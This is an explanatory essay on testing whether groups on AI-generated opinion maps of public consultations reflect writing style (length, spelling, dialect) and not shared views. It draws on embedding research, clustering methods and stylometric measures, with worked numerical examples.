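# How to tell whether a cluster on an opinion map reflects writing style

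## What is an opinion map, and how can writing style create a group on it?

An opinion map sorts the participants in a public consultation, or their comments, into groups meant to represent shared views. Public bodies use such maps when they ask an open question and receive more answers than their staff can easily read. In August and September 2025, Hiroshima Prefecture in Japan asked residents how digital technology could improve work, daily life and public services. The prefecture's notice of results, *ＡＩ技術を活用したアンケート結果について* (2025), reports 2,953 comments. Software extracted 3,179 separate opinions from them and arranged these in 140 small groups and 20 large ones. Each large group has a name, a short description and a count of its opinions. For example, the group on older people and digital support has 347 opinions, and the one on online voting has 114.

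The software compares texts, and two texts can resemble each other because their writers want the same thing or because they write in the same way. Readers of the map will assume that the people in a group think alike. A *cluster* is a group of points that an algorithm puts together because they lie close to one another. A *stylistic cluster* is one whose members write in a similar way but share no distinct opinion once the analyst holds style constant.

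An analyst who suspects that a cluster reflects writing style can test for this on the finished map without collecting new data, for instance by trying to predict cluster membership from spelling errors and comment length. No published study appears to have run the full set of such tests on a real consultation. The evidence for them comes from related research on embeddings, political texts and online comments.

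An invented example will serve throughout. A town asks residents whether it should close its centre to cars, and 600 people write one comment each. Software sorts them into cluster A (200 people), B (180), C (120) and D (100). The labels of the first three name positions: "close the centre for cleaner air", "protect shops and deliveries", "close it, with exemptions for disabled drivers". The comments in D are short and full of misspellings, and their label is "frustrated residents". One of them reads "about time, trafic is a joke". Another reads "joke of an idea, were do we park". The first writer wants the closure and the second does not. (Two comments settle nothing about the other 98 people, of course.)

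### From comments to labelled groups

Many tools begin by splitting comments into separate points. In Kouchou AI, the tool behind the 2025 map, a large language model (LLM) extracts each point a resident makes and adds missing subjects and references so that each sentence can stand alone. This can change what the resident wrote. When Hiroshima Prefecture's AI laboratory tested the tool with its standard instructions, the LLM turned a comment that read only "applying for bulky waste collection" into a statement that people need information about applying. With instructions written by prefecture staff, it turned the same comment into a request to digitalise the application. The standard instructions also led it to turn "don't know" into an opinion that the question was unclear and needed more detail.

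Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, found the same problem in the Grand Débat National, France's nationwide consultation of 2019. They examined 100 LLM rewrites of citizens' points that human annotators had corrected, and 72 per cent of the errors were additions of analysis or conclusions absent from the original. Terse comments, like those from writers in D, presumably leave the most room for such additions.

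The next step gives each text an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of each list's magnitude, so that only direction counts. The result is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites; cosine distance is 1 minus this number. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of LLMs that analyse public comments, keeps merging groups of short argument labels as long as their average similarity is at least 0.6, so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" count as one concern. A shared demand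 can raise the similarity between two texts, and so, in principle, can a shared habit of leaving out verbs, but the number alone can't be used to tell these causes apart.

Many pipelines shorten embeddings before clustering because they are long. Those in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots tuned to individual users, have 3,072 entries. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions along which the points vary most, while UMAP, a newer method, is designed to keep each point's near neighbours near. An analyst checking a map needs to know which version of the embeddings the algorithm clustered. *PRISM-X* draws its map in two dimensions but clusters in twenty, whereas Kouchou AI clusters the two-dimensional version, so any distortion from the compression carries over into its groups.

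The next step is to cluster the points. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups in advance. The algorithm assigns every point to the nearest of that many centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It puts every comment in a group, including comments with almost no content. HDBSCAN instead finds dense regions. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), which uses HDBSCAN to sort research abstracts, explains that it needs no preset number of clusters and marks outliers. It needs a minimum cluster size, which *PRISM-X* sets for its broad groups at ten texts or one per cent of the total, whichever is larger. On the invented map, that rule would allow a cluster of ten people, so ten residents who type in capitals could form one if the embedding model happened to place their comments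 close together.

A common score for the outcome is the *silhouette*. For a comment $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. If a comment in D lies on average 0.30 from the rest of D and 0.40 from the members of A, the nearest other cluster, its score is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25. Averaging over all members of a cluster gives the cluster's score, and averaging over all comments gives the map's. A high average for D would mean that its comments are well separated from the others, but the separation could come from either opinion or spelling.

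The French data suggest how much a score of this kind can depend on the way people write. Lequeu and colleagues took the separate points that citizens had made, rewrote each in a clear, uniform style, and clustered both versions with UMAP and HDBSCAN. The average silhouette rose from 0.46 for the original wording to 0.59 for the rewritten version. The groups' membership also changed. An LLM compared pairs of texts from the two sets of clusters, reading the original wording in both cases so that its choice could not simply reflect tidier prose. In 90 per cent of comparisons, it judged the pair from the rewriting-based clusters more coherent. The experiment does not isolate style, because the rewriting also supplied missing context, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from each change.

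Finally somebody, or more often an LLM, has to name the groups. The labelling model usually sees only a sample. In *PRISM-X* it receives the ten most characteristic terms of a cluster and the three texts nearest its centre; in the study of research abstracts it receives fifteen abstracts. Its instructions matter too. When Hiroshima Prefecture's laboratory used the tool's standard prompt, 16 of the 20 top-level labels contained the word "digital". With a prompt that asked for everyday areas of life the figure was 6 of 20. (The two sets of labels did not belong to identical clusters, so some of the difference may lie in the grouping.)

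### Maps of text and maps of votes

The best-known opinion map comes from Polis, an open-source platform that groups participants by how they vote rather than by what they write. Participants submit short statements and vote on the statements of others. Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis in its 2015 consultation on ride-sharing. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the data as a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. In the simplest case, an entry is 1 if the participant approves of the statement, 0 if not, and blank if the participant's attitude is unknown. *Draft for Open Data README*, by the practitioner nishio, describes a Polis map in Japan on which 4,400 people voted. PCA reduced the vote data to fewer dimensions, k-means grouped the participants, and in some cases four groups emerged.

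A matrix of votes does not include a voter's spelling. Someone who writes nothing still gets a place on the map, and each group comes with a record of what its members voted for and against. Style can still matter indirectly, since a clumsy statement may attract fewer approving votes than a polished one with the same content. This all applies only to the groups of participants. The code in *Polis 2.0 Pipeline* also appears to place statements on a second map according to their content, and wording can affect where they land on that map.

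Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, processes free text differently depending on the version. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a version in which an LLM reads all responses, drafts a two-level list of topics, extracts claims, assigns each claim to a topic and merges duplicates. This account contains no embedding step, so style could enter only through the LLM's reading. Another version, described in nishio's notes in *Talk to the City*, finds clusters with UMAP and HDBSCAN. Kouchou AI is a Japanese adaptation of Talk to the City. Scribe, which EDICa (2025) presents as a tool for surveys and consultations, follows the standard route of splitting long responses, embedding them, clustering them and having an LLM summarise each cluster. An analyst therefore cannot infer from a tool's name alone how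 style might have reached the map.

### Why a false group matters

People act on these groups. Hiroshima Prefecture said it would share its results with the relevant departments to inform digital policy. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) lists the leaders of unions and government agencies among the main intended users of Talk to the City. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has used the tool in consultations, including one on same-sex marriage.

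In the invented town, a council that reads the map at face value sees 100 frustrated residents, a sixth of everyone who wrote in, and may try to placate a constituency that does not exist. The counts for the other clusters are also wrong, which is harder to notice. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in D want what cluster A wants. The map then shows 200 people behind that position when there are 260, and the missing 60 are the ones who write least fluently. This error systematically undercounts people whom consultations already struggle to hear.

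The same mistake could affect AI systems. AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* lists a report on the public's priorities for AI deployment among its examples. If a developer used such group summaries to decide which values to train into a model, they would treat any cluster based on typing habits as a set of values.

### Where style ends and content begins

All of this assumes that style can be separated from opinion. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues start from the common distinction between how something is said and what is said. Their working definition of a style is a set of distinctive patterns in the language of a person, group or situation, at any level from spelling and word choice to sentence structure and the organisation of a whole text. They add that these patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic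 meaning". The definition does not exclude dialect, though many linguists treat it as a separate kind of variation.

Some linguists at least partly reject the separation between style and content. In a consultation, for example, "I would favour a phased restriction" and "get the cars OUT" both support closing the town centre to cars. The second is more informal, but it also expresses urgency, which a council might reasonably treat as part of the opinion. Length also involves both style and content, because a six-word comment is terse and has little room for reasons.

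The objection is correct, and it limits what any test can show, but testing is still useful because some properties of a text can vary a great deal while the writer's position stays the same. For example, spelling "traffic" with one *f* or two doesn't indicate a writer's position on parking. Measurable properties of how a text is written are called its *stylometric features*. An analyst can begin with the features that are least plausibly content, such as the rate of spelling errors, and treat length or angry punctuation with more caution.

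### Three routes from style to a cluster

Writing style can create a group most directly through the embedding. Models learn to produce embeddings partly by predicting words, which requires information about style because the likely next word in a text message differs from the likely next word in a legal letter. Wegmann and colleagues therefore describe embeddings built to capture meaning as often sensitive to style as well. However, they also compared reasoning that two AI models, Gemini and DeepSeek, had written out on the same problems. Embeddings trained on style told the two models apart, while meaning-based embeddings overlapped, so an ordinary embedding will not necessarily sort texts by author or style. Those reasoning texts had plenty of shared content to keep them close together, though. A comment of six misspelled words has far less content, so style may account for more of its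 position.

A cluster can look stylistic even when the embedding responds only to content, because the same circumstances can shape both how people write and what they think. Lequeu and colleagues cite research that links clarity of writing to socioeconomic status. In the invented town, residents of the outer estates might have had less schooling, speak a regional variety of the language and depend on their cars because few buses reach them. They would then write in similar ways and raise the same objection, so poor spelling would mark the group even though its objection was real.

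In the third route, writing style distorts the cluster's name but not the grouping. An LLM that labels D from the three comments nearest its centre uses only three per cent of the cluster. If those three are angry, it may well choose "frustrated residents", which describes a mood and omits what the residents want. D might consist of people who share one specific demand, such as a car park at the edge of town, in which case the remedy would be a better label.

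More than one route can contribute to the same cluster, so it is important to distinguish two similar claims. "Style predicts membership" means that a model given only stylometric features can predict who is in D better than chance. The much stronger claim, "style explains the cluster", means that D has no distinct opinion once style is held constant, so its members would have been scattered among A, B and C if their comments had been well spelled. In the town with the outer estates, spelling and dialect could predict membership of D very well, but a council that dismissed the cluster as an artefact on that evidence would be ignoring the objections of people who cannot get to the centre without a car.

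## How much does writing style move a text embedding?

Style can hold cluster D together only if its effect on the members' embeddings is large enough relative to the effect of their differences of opinion. Researchers have measured how far embeddings move when dialect, spelling, formality or length changes. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in which embedding model each study used and how much else varied between the texts. In one study, changing the dialect barely moved a text's embedding, while in another, comment length accounted for most of a supposed political trend.

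### Same meaning, different spelling

k-means works with distances, so it helps to convert cosines into distances first. If a pipeline scales every embedding to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,u\cdot v=2\,(1-\cos(u,v))$$

Identical embeddings have a squared distance of 0, and embeddings at right angles have one of 2.

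In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a compact embedding model, to compare English texts that share a meaning but differ in dialect. A rule-based program created some of the pairs by turning standard American English sentences into five other varieties, including Appalachian and Singaporean English. Across 429 sentences, all five varieties had an average cosine similarity above 0.98 with the originals. For other pairs, people had rewritten African American English tweets in standard American English, and these averaged 0.92. Unrelated documents averaged 0.41. For comparison, Yang also damaged the standard version of each tweet by swapping, dropping or randomly capitalizing letters.

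| Difference between the two texts | Average cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect, rule-based rewrite | above 0.98 | below 0.04 |
| Letters swapped (5% probability) | 0.956 | 0.09 |
| Dialect, human rewrite of a tweet | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Letters dropped (15% probability) | 0.840 | 0.32 |
| Capitals alternating or scattered | 0.702 to 0.786 | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| Unrelated documents | 0.41 | 1.18 |

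The true figure for dialect probably lies between 0.92 and 0.98. A program changes only the features its rules cover, so 0.98 may be too high for real speech. A person who rewrites a tweet may also change its meaning a little, which would make 0.92 too low. The damaged tweets may not represent real comments either. The resident who wrote "about time, trafic is a joke" dropped one letter out of 23, far fewer than Yang's 15 per cent. Few people alternate their capitals, and Yang did not test comments typed entirely in capitals. Still, alternating capitals, which changes no words, moved these embeddings about three times as far as dialect did in squared distance.

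The dialect shift of 0.16 is about a seventh of the distance between unrelated documents, but that is the wrong comparison for an opinion map. All 600 residents in the invented town answered the same question, and most of them mention cars, shops and parking whichever side they take. Assume that two comments with opposing positions have a cosine of 0.80, which makes their squared distance 0.40. The dialect shift would then be two fifths of that distance, and the 0.32 shift from dropped letters would be four fifths.

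Cosines from one model also mean little in another. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, embedded sentences from scientific papers and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with three widely used models. The average cosine distance between sentences settled at around 0.2 with one model, 0.6 with another and 0.8 with the third, although the models perform about equally well in practice. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found an even wider spread on Reddit comments. The average cosine between random pairs was 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa. So a cosine of 0.92, which in Yang's model describes a tweet and its faithful rewrite, is about average for two random Reddit comments in DeBERTa. An analyst needs to know the average cosine between comments on a map before applying any of these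 numbers to it.

### Length

Text length has the largest documented effect. Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit began to write more alike after December 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals changed far less. The study used comments from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of comments in each group and month. Liu and Shu later reexamined the same 6.06 million comments and found that the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and had then stopped shrinking.

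To isolate the effect of length, they cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Under DeBERTa, a general language model not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. That rise is eight times the reported change among conservatives. In squared distance, the ten-word versions were three times as far apart as the 150-word versions (0.19 against 0.06). Training a model on sentence similarity did not reliably reduce this effect. BGE and mpnet both have such training, but BGE's average rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet's stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

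Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed in this experiment, which is not quite right, since a comment cut to ten words also loses most of its reasons. Gao and colleagues argue that length is not the real cause at all. An embedding model has to pool all of a text's words into one embedding, and a text that covers several things ends up somewhere between them. They prove this for a simplified case in which the text's embedding is the average of its $k$ sentence embeddings. If $p$ is the average cosine distance between the sentences, the average distance $m$ from the text to its own sentences is

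$$m=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,p}$$

A comment with one sentence lies at the same point as that sentence. A comment with four sentences that are 0.4 apart on average lies 1 − √0.7, or about 0.16, from them on average. Long comments that mix several reasons therefore tend to move towards the middle of the map, close to other long comments. In a check with a BGE model on texts of ten sentences, the average distance between a text's sentences and the average distance from the text to its sentences rose together, as predicted (rank correlation 0.88).

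If Gao and colleagues are right, part of the apparent effect of length comes from content. A tool that embeds whole comments will mix a resident's points on parking, buses and air quality into a single position. Splitting comments into separate points first, as Kouchou AI does, should avoid much of this problem.

Liu and Shu then tested how much of the original political finding comment length alone could produce. They used a *placebo test*, which reruns an analysis on data in which only the suspected nuisance remains. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length drawn from all groups and months, so that the groups no longer differed by topic, political side, date or author, and repeated this fifty times. Under DeBERTa, the change among conservatives exceeded the change among liberals by 0.0089 in the real data and by an average of 0.0072 in the placebo data, 81 per cent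 of the original difference.

The replacement comments were still real, and a short comment from 2019 may differ in substance from a short comment from 2024. To avoid this problem, Liu and Shu ran a simulation in which they cut a single pool of 8,000 long comments to match the lengths each group had used in each month. Any remaining difference between groups had to come from length. The simulation reproduced 78 per cent of the effect under DeBERTa and 96 per cent under BGE. Under mpnet the simulated and observed effects were nearly equal (0.0032 and 0.0031), but the observed effect was too small to be statistically significant.

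The direction of the length effect can also differ between models. On answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, Liu and Shu found that similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words under mpnet, and hardly changed under BGE. So you cannot tell from a model's name alone whether short comments will crowd together or spread out on a particular map.

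The 81 per cent describes a trend in average similarity, not the share of a cluster that style explains. Length was almost useless for telling the two political camps apart. Its *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, was 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing. After Liu and Shu removed the part of the embeddings that length could predict, a classifier using what remained scored as high as 0.69. Length can therefore change how similar a group's members appear even when it barely helps predict who belongs to the group.

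### Sorting texts by style

Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) found in *STEB* that ordinary embeddings are bad at sorting texts by style, despite effects of this size. They assembled 96 datasets in seven languages and tested 40 models. In the clustering task, k-means is given the correct number of groups and divides the embeddings among them. The groups are then scored on how well they match a label such as the author, the level of formality or the language model that wrote the text, with 100 being a perfect match. Three prominent models trained to capture meaning scored between 2.7 and 11.1. The task is hard even for models trained on style, the best of which scored 25.9.

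The models' scores fit the length experiment fairly well. The large version of DeBERTa scored 21.4, close to the best style model, while mpnet, the model that length hardly affected, scored 8.5. An analyst has more reason to suspect style when a map uses a general language model like DeBERTa than when it uses mpnet.

However, an embedding can contain the information even if its clustering score is low. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict linguistic features from each embedding. Each feature had five equally common levels, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 43 to 49 per cent of the time with the three meaning-trained models.

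Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, reached a compatible result by another method. They trained a small layer on top of an unchanged embedding model for each of about 20 datasets, some about meaning and others about styles such as offensive or poetic language. Layers trained on different meaning datasets agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9 in one of the two models tested. Layers trained on style did not transfer to meaning, or even to other styles. Yamauchi and Aizawa conclude that the original space mainly encodes meaning and must be transformed substantially to reveal style.

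Rewriting experiments show that style still affects how well embeddings perform. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had an LLM rewrite the texts in standard tests, for instance from formal to informal English, and measured how much worse embedding models then performed. On English texts, eleven models lost an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 excluding translations into other languages. The 4.6 points also cover paraphrases, summaries and expansions, so the loss from style alone is unclear.

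Embeddings shifted substantially even when human raters judged the LLM's rewrite faithful, so changes in meaning don't seem to explain all of the movement. For most kinds of rewriting, the raters' scores correlated only weakly with how far the embedding moved (about −0.20, measured with one embedding model). The LLM may still have changed the meaning somewhat, since raters gave its changes of formality 3.95 out of 5 for making the change while preserving the meaning. In three families of embedding models, larger versions scored higher overall, but rewriting still lowered scores by around five points in most cases.

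### When everyone writes about the same thing

Everyone in a consultation answers the same question, so the most relevant experiments hold the topic fixed and vary the style. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) uses texts by two French writers. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* retells one small incident on a bus in dozens of styles, while Félix Fénéon's three-line news items cover many events in a single ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each writer and had GPT-4o swap the styles, rewriting the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's many styles. They did this in French and English, embedded all the texts with twelve models and measured how far each group spread around its centre.

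Topic affected the spread of the embeddings more than style did. The group with many topics and one style spread further than the group with one topic and many styles under nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English. Style also had an effect, but a less consistent one. When the topics varied, mixing styles increased the spread under every model. But when every text told the bus story, two models in French and six in English showed the reverse, with the texts in mixed styles spreading significantly less than those in Fénéon's style.

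The English experiment has a flaw that may explain some of these reversals. Its instructions for rewriting the bus story in Fénéon's style also demanded fewer than 30 words, so length changed along with style, and Liu and Shu's results show that short texts can lie further apart under some models. The French instructions set no such limit. (All these spreads come from two-dimensional UMAP projections, which can distort distances, so the figures should not be read too finely.)

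In the same study, Icard and colleagues tested whether k-means with four clusters would recover their four sets of texts, two of which tell the same bus story. With Mistral's embeddings reduced to two dimensions, the match was good, scoring 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English on a combined measure where 1 is perfect. The average across the twelve models was roughly two thirds. So k-means can separate texts on one topic by how they are written, at least with some models. But GPT-4o wrote one version of the bus story and a human wrote the other, so the clusters may partly reflect that difference.

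A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), examined excerpts from novels by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. As its authors point out, the novels differ in topic as well as style, and the excerpts therefore cannot show the effect of style alone, so the study also had three LLMs rewrite another set of bus stories in the manner of each novelist. Across thirteen embedding models, it then compared differences in features such as sentence length and letter frequencies with differences in how far texts lay from the centre of their group. For the rewritten stories, the strongest correlation was 0.175, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation. The feature was the density of names of people and places, which many readers would count as content.

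### Why a model that is weak at style can still cluster by it

A linear classifier can find the direction in an embedding that carries formality or spelling, even if texts differ only slightly along it, and ignore all the others. k-means uses every direction, weighted by how far the points spread along it, so when a collection covers many topics, as it does in most of the tests of style, the topics usually determine the groups. An embedding model can therefore contain plenty of information about style and still score badly when k-means is used to group texts by style.

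The balance changes when everyone writes about the same topic. Suppose a simplified version of the invented town has four equally large groups: fluent supporters of the closure, fluent opponents, terse supporters and terse opponents. We assume a squared distance of 0.40 between the centres of the two fluent groups, as before, but only 0.09 between those of the two terse groups, because short comments contain few words that reveal a position. We also assume that terseness moves everybody by a squared distance of 0.16 at right angles to opinion. The squared distance between fluent and terse writers on the same side is then 0.19, because the terse groups also lie closer to the middle of the opinion range.

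k-means minimises the squared distances inside its groups. If the analyst sets it to find two, it can merge the four groups by position, at a cost proportional to 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, or by style, at 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. It merges them by position. If the analyst sets it to find three, it needs to merge only one pair, and the cheapest pair is the terse supporters and the terse opponents. The map then has one cluster for the closure, one against it and one full of short comments from both sides, just like D. Nothing about the embedding has changed between the two runs. (The calculation ignores the scatter inside each group, which would blur the result on a real map.)

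The example depends most on the 0.09. If the terse comments had expressed their positions as clearly as the fluent ones, merging the terse groups would have added 0.40 to the k-means error, and k-means would instead have merged a fluent group with a terse one on the same side. A stylistic cluster is therefore most likely when the style also leaves little opinion for the embedding to pick up, as in six-word comments.

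### A shared direction

The example also assumes that terseness moves every comment the same way. A squared distance of 0.16 is a move of 0.4. If all 100 comments in D move by 0.4 in the same direction, their centre moves by 0.4 and the distances between them don't change. If each comment moves by 0.4 in its own random direction, the moves largely cancel out and the centre moves by only about 0.4/√100 = 0.04, but the squared distance between any two comments grows by about 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Personal quirks of spelling would therefore scatter the comments in D and make a cluster less likely.

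Average cosines like Yang's cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure the size of a shift and not its direction. Yang also offers indirect evidence on direction, from nine language models that generate text. For all nine, a linear classifier identified a problem's dialect from the model's internal state at the moment of answering, with at least 99 per cent accuracy. That would hardly be possible unless dialect moved many texts in a common direction. However, these internal states do not come from EmbeddingGemma or any other embedding model, and nobody clusters consultation comments with them.

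Liu and Shu measured the effect of length directly in embeddings. They found that the embeddings of longer comments point more closely in the average direction of the whole collection, with correlations between this closeness and the logarithm of length of 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. After they subtracted the average DeBERTa embedding, which removes what all comments have in common, very short and very long comments still each occupied their own region. The ten-word versions had an average cosine of 0.337 with each other and the 150-word versions 0.321, compared with 0.026 for the forty-word versions.

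After the average embedding was subtracted, the five leading directions under DeBERTa accounted for 85 per cent of the average similarity, and their monthly contributions had correlations above 0.8 with comment length. PCA also begins by subtracting the average, so a map that uses it to keep only a few leading directions may keep length and discard finer differences of opinion. Under mpnet, the length signal was weaker and lay in less prominent directions.

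On the invented map, the comments in D more plausibly cluster because they are short than because they contain misspellings. Short texts' embeddings can shift in the same direction, while spelling mistakes differ from writer to writer. A shared dialect would be an exception, since its speakers may use the same nonstandard spellings.

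## Which features of writing can be measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Cluster D looks stylistic because its comments are short and full of misspellings, but testing that impression requires measuring every comment on the map. Readability, spelling errors, length and a dialect score are stylometric features that take little computation. Software can measure length almost without error. The other three are much less reliable on short comments, and a dialect score can be wrong even on long ones.

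If the tool had an LLM extract points from the comments, the features are worth computing on both the original comments and the extracted points. The comments show how residents write, but the embedding model received only the extracted points, in which the LLM may have corrected the spelling. Suppose the LLM corrected every misspelling in cluster D. The misspellings could not then have affected the embeddings directly. If they still predicted membership of D, the analyst would need another explanation, such as the details that LLMs tend to add to terse comments.

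Measurements of style can also depend on the software version. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, tried to rebuild an earlier system that identified AI-written text partly by its style. They could not reproduce it exactly, in part because its linguistic features depend on the version of spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. Their feature counts were close to the originals for English but differed more for Spanish. An analyst should process all the comments in one run and record the versions used.

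### Readability

The best-known readability score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

A readability formula gives a higher grade to text with longer sentences and longer words. On an opinion map, the grade would be a rough measure of how formal or practised the writing is. Even that use is questionable, because the formula estimates how hard a text is to read, and a skilled writer may produce very easy text.

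A comment of 20 words and 28 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 8.7 (7.8 + 16.52 − 15.59) if it is one sentence. If a full stop divides it into two sentences, the first term halves and the grade falls to 4.8. A resident typing on a phone who leaves out that full stop therefore appears to write about four school years above one who includes it. This makes the score unreliable for the informal writing that the analyst wants to detect.

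Topic words also distort the grade. If the council's question uses the word "pedestrianisation", some residents will repeat it. Using it instead of "ban" adds six syllables, which raises the grade of a 20-word comment by 3.5. In a six-word comment, each extra syllable adds almost two grades, so replacing "trafic" with "congestion" in "about time, trafic is a joke" raises the grade from 2.5 to about 4.5. Some grades are meaningless, such as the −2.2 for "get the cars OUT".

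Punctuation is a further problem in dictated comments, because another person or a speech recogniser adds it. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025) uses two transcriptions of the same telephone calls, one punctuated like written text and one with almost no punctuation. In a sample about pets, one speaker's 32 words form at least four sentences in the first transcription and have no full stop in the second. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, the two versions would be more than nine grade levels apart.

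An analyst can avoid some of this by splitting the score into its parts, since syllables per word do not depend on full stops. Whether a comment contains any sentence punctuation is also informative, and is easy to record as a yes-or-no feature. Neither change reduces the effect of the topic words.

### Spelling errors

The spelling error rate is the number of misspelled words divided by the number of words. A simple checker looks each word up in a dictionary, so it misses errors that produce another word. In "joke of an idea, were do we park", the writer means "where", but "were" is in the dictionary, so the checker finds no errors. Phones also correct spelling as people type, so a low rate may be due more to the device than to the writer's spelling.

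Spell checkers also flag correct words, especially the names of streets, shops and bus companies. These false alarms are more common in some parts of the map than others, because residents who worry about a particular street will name it, and the checker may count the name as a spelling error. Adding local names to the dictionary before the count is tedious but necessary.

Dialect causes a similar problem. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) compared the vocabulary of US tweets with a dictionary of 627,685 words. Of the words strongly associated with African American neighbourhoods, 79.1 per cent were missing from the dictionary, compared with 58.2 per cent of those strongly associated with white neighbourhoods. These are shares of distinct words, so a rare spelling counts as much as a common one, and the share of missing words in an ordinary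 tweet would be much lower. Some of the missing forms have their own function. A spellchecker would mark "thoe" as a misspelling of "though", but Twitter users wrote it at the end of a sentence for emphasis, as in "Girl Madison outfit THOE".

Even a perfect checker would have too little text to work with. If a resident misspells a share $p$ of all words and the errors are independent, the standard error of the rate measured on $n$ words is

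$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a resident's true error rate is 5 per cent, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for a 20-word comment, about as large as the rate itself, and 8.9 points for a six-word comment. This resident has a 36 per cent chance of writing 20 words without an error, but could easily make two errors in the next 20 and score 10 per cent.

### Length

Word count is the easiest feature to measure, but analysts should use its logarithm. The difference between 5 and 10 words matters far more than the difference between 105 and 110, and every doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm. Liu and Shu also found that the logarithm of length was related to the position of Reddit comments in embedding space. Using the logarithm reduces the influence of very long comments on a model. Adding 1 to the count before taking the logarithm keeps residents who sent only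 an emoji in the data.

Length reflects both style and content. If the mapping tool has already split comments into separate points, the analyst can partly separate the two:

$$\log(\text{words})=\log(\text{points})+\log\!\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{points}}\right)$$

The length of a response can be divided into the number of points, which is closer to content, and the number of words per point, which is closer to style. If two residents each write 40 words, one who gives four reasons is much terser than one who gives a single reason. This division is only as good as the LLM's count of points, and even words per point partly reflects content, since people explain an unusual reason at greater length than a familiar one.

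Length also affects the other measurements. A short comment is more likely than a long one to have an extreme error rate or readability grade, because each word or syllable has a larger effect on the result. The comments in D could therefore look unusual on several features only because they are short.

### How a dialect classifier works

A *dialect classifier* estimates from a text how likely it is to be in a given language variety. The model by Blodgett and colleagues is one of the most widely used for African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. They had no dialect labels for the tweets, so they used location. They looked up the US Census area, typically one with 600 to 3,000 residents, that each of 59.2 million tweets from 2013 came from. For each user, they then averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas the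 user tweeted from.

The model then learned four lists of word frequencies, one for each category, by assigning every word in every tweet to a category and revising the assignments over and over. The probability of assigning word $w$ in tweet $m$ by author $u$ to category $k$ is

$$p(k)\propto\frac{N_{wk}+\beta/V}{N_k+\beta}\times\frac{N_{mk}+\alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m+\alpha}$$

The first fraction is large if the word often belongs to category $k$ in other tweets. $N_{wk}$ is the number of times it does, $N_k$ is the number of all words in the category, and $\beta$, spread over the $V$ words of the vocabulary, prevents zeros. The second fraction combines the tweet's other words with its author's neighbourhood. $N_{mk}$ is the number of other words in the tweet that currently belong to category $k$, $N_m$ is the number of all other words in the tweet, and $\pi_{uk}$ is the category's share in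 the places the author tweets from. A tweet's dialect score is the share of the tweet that the model attributes to the African American category.

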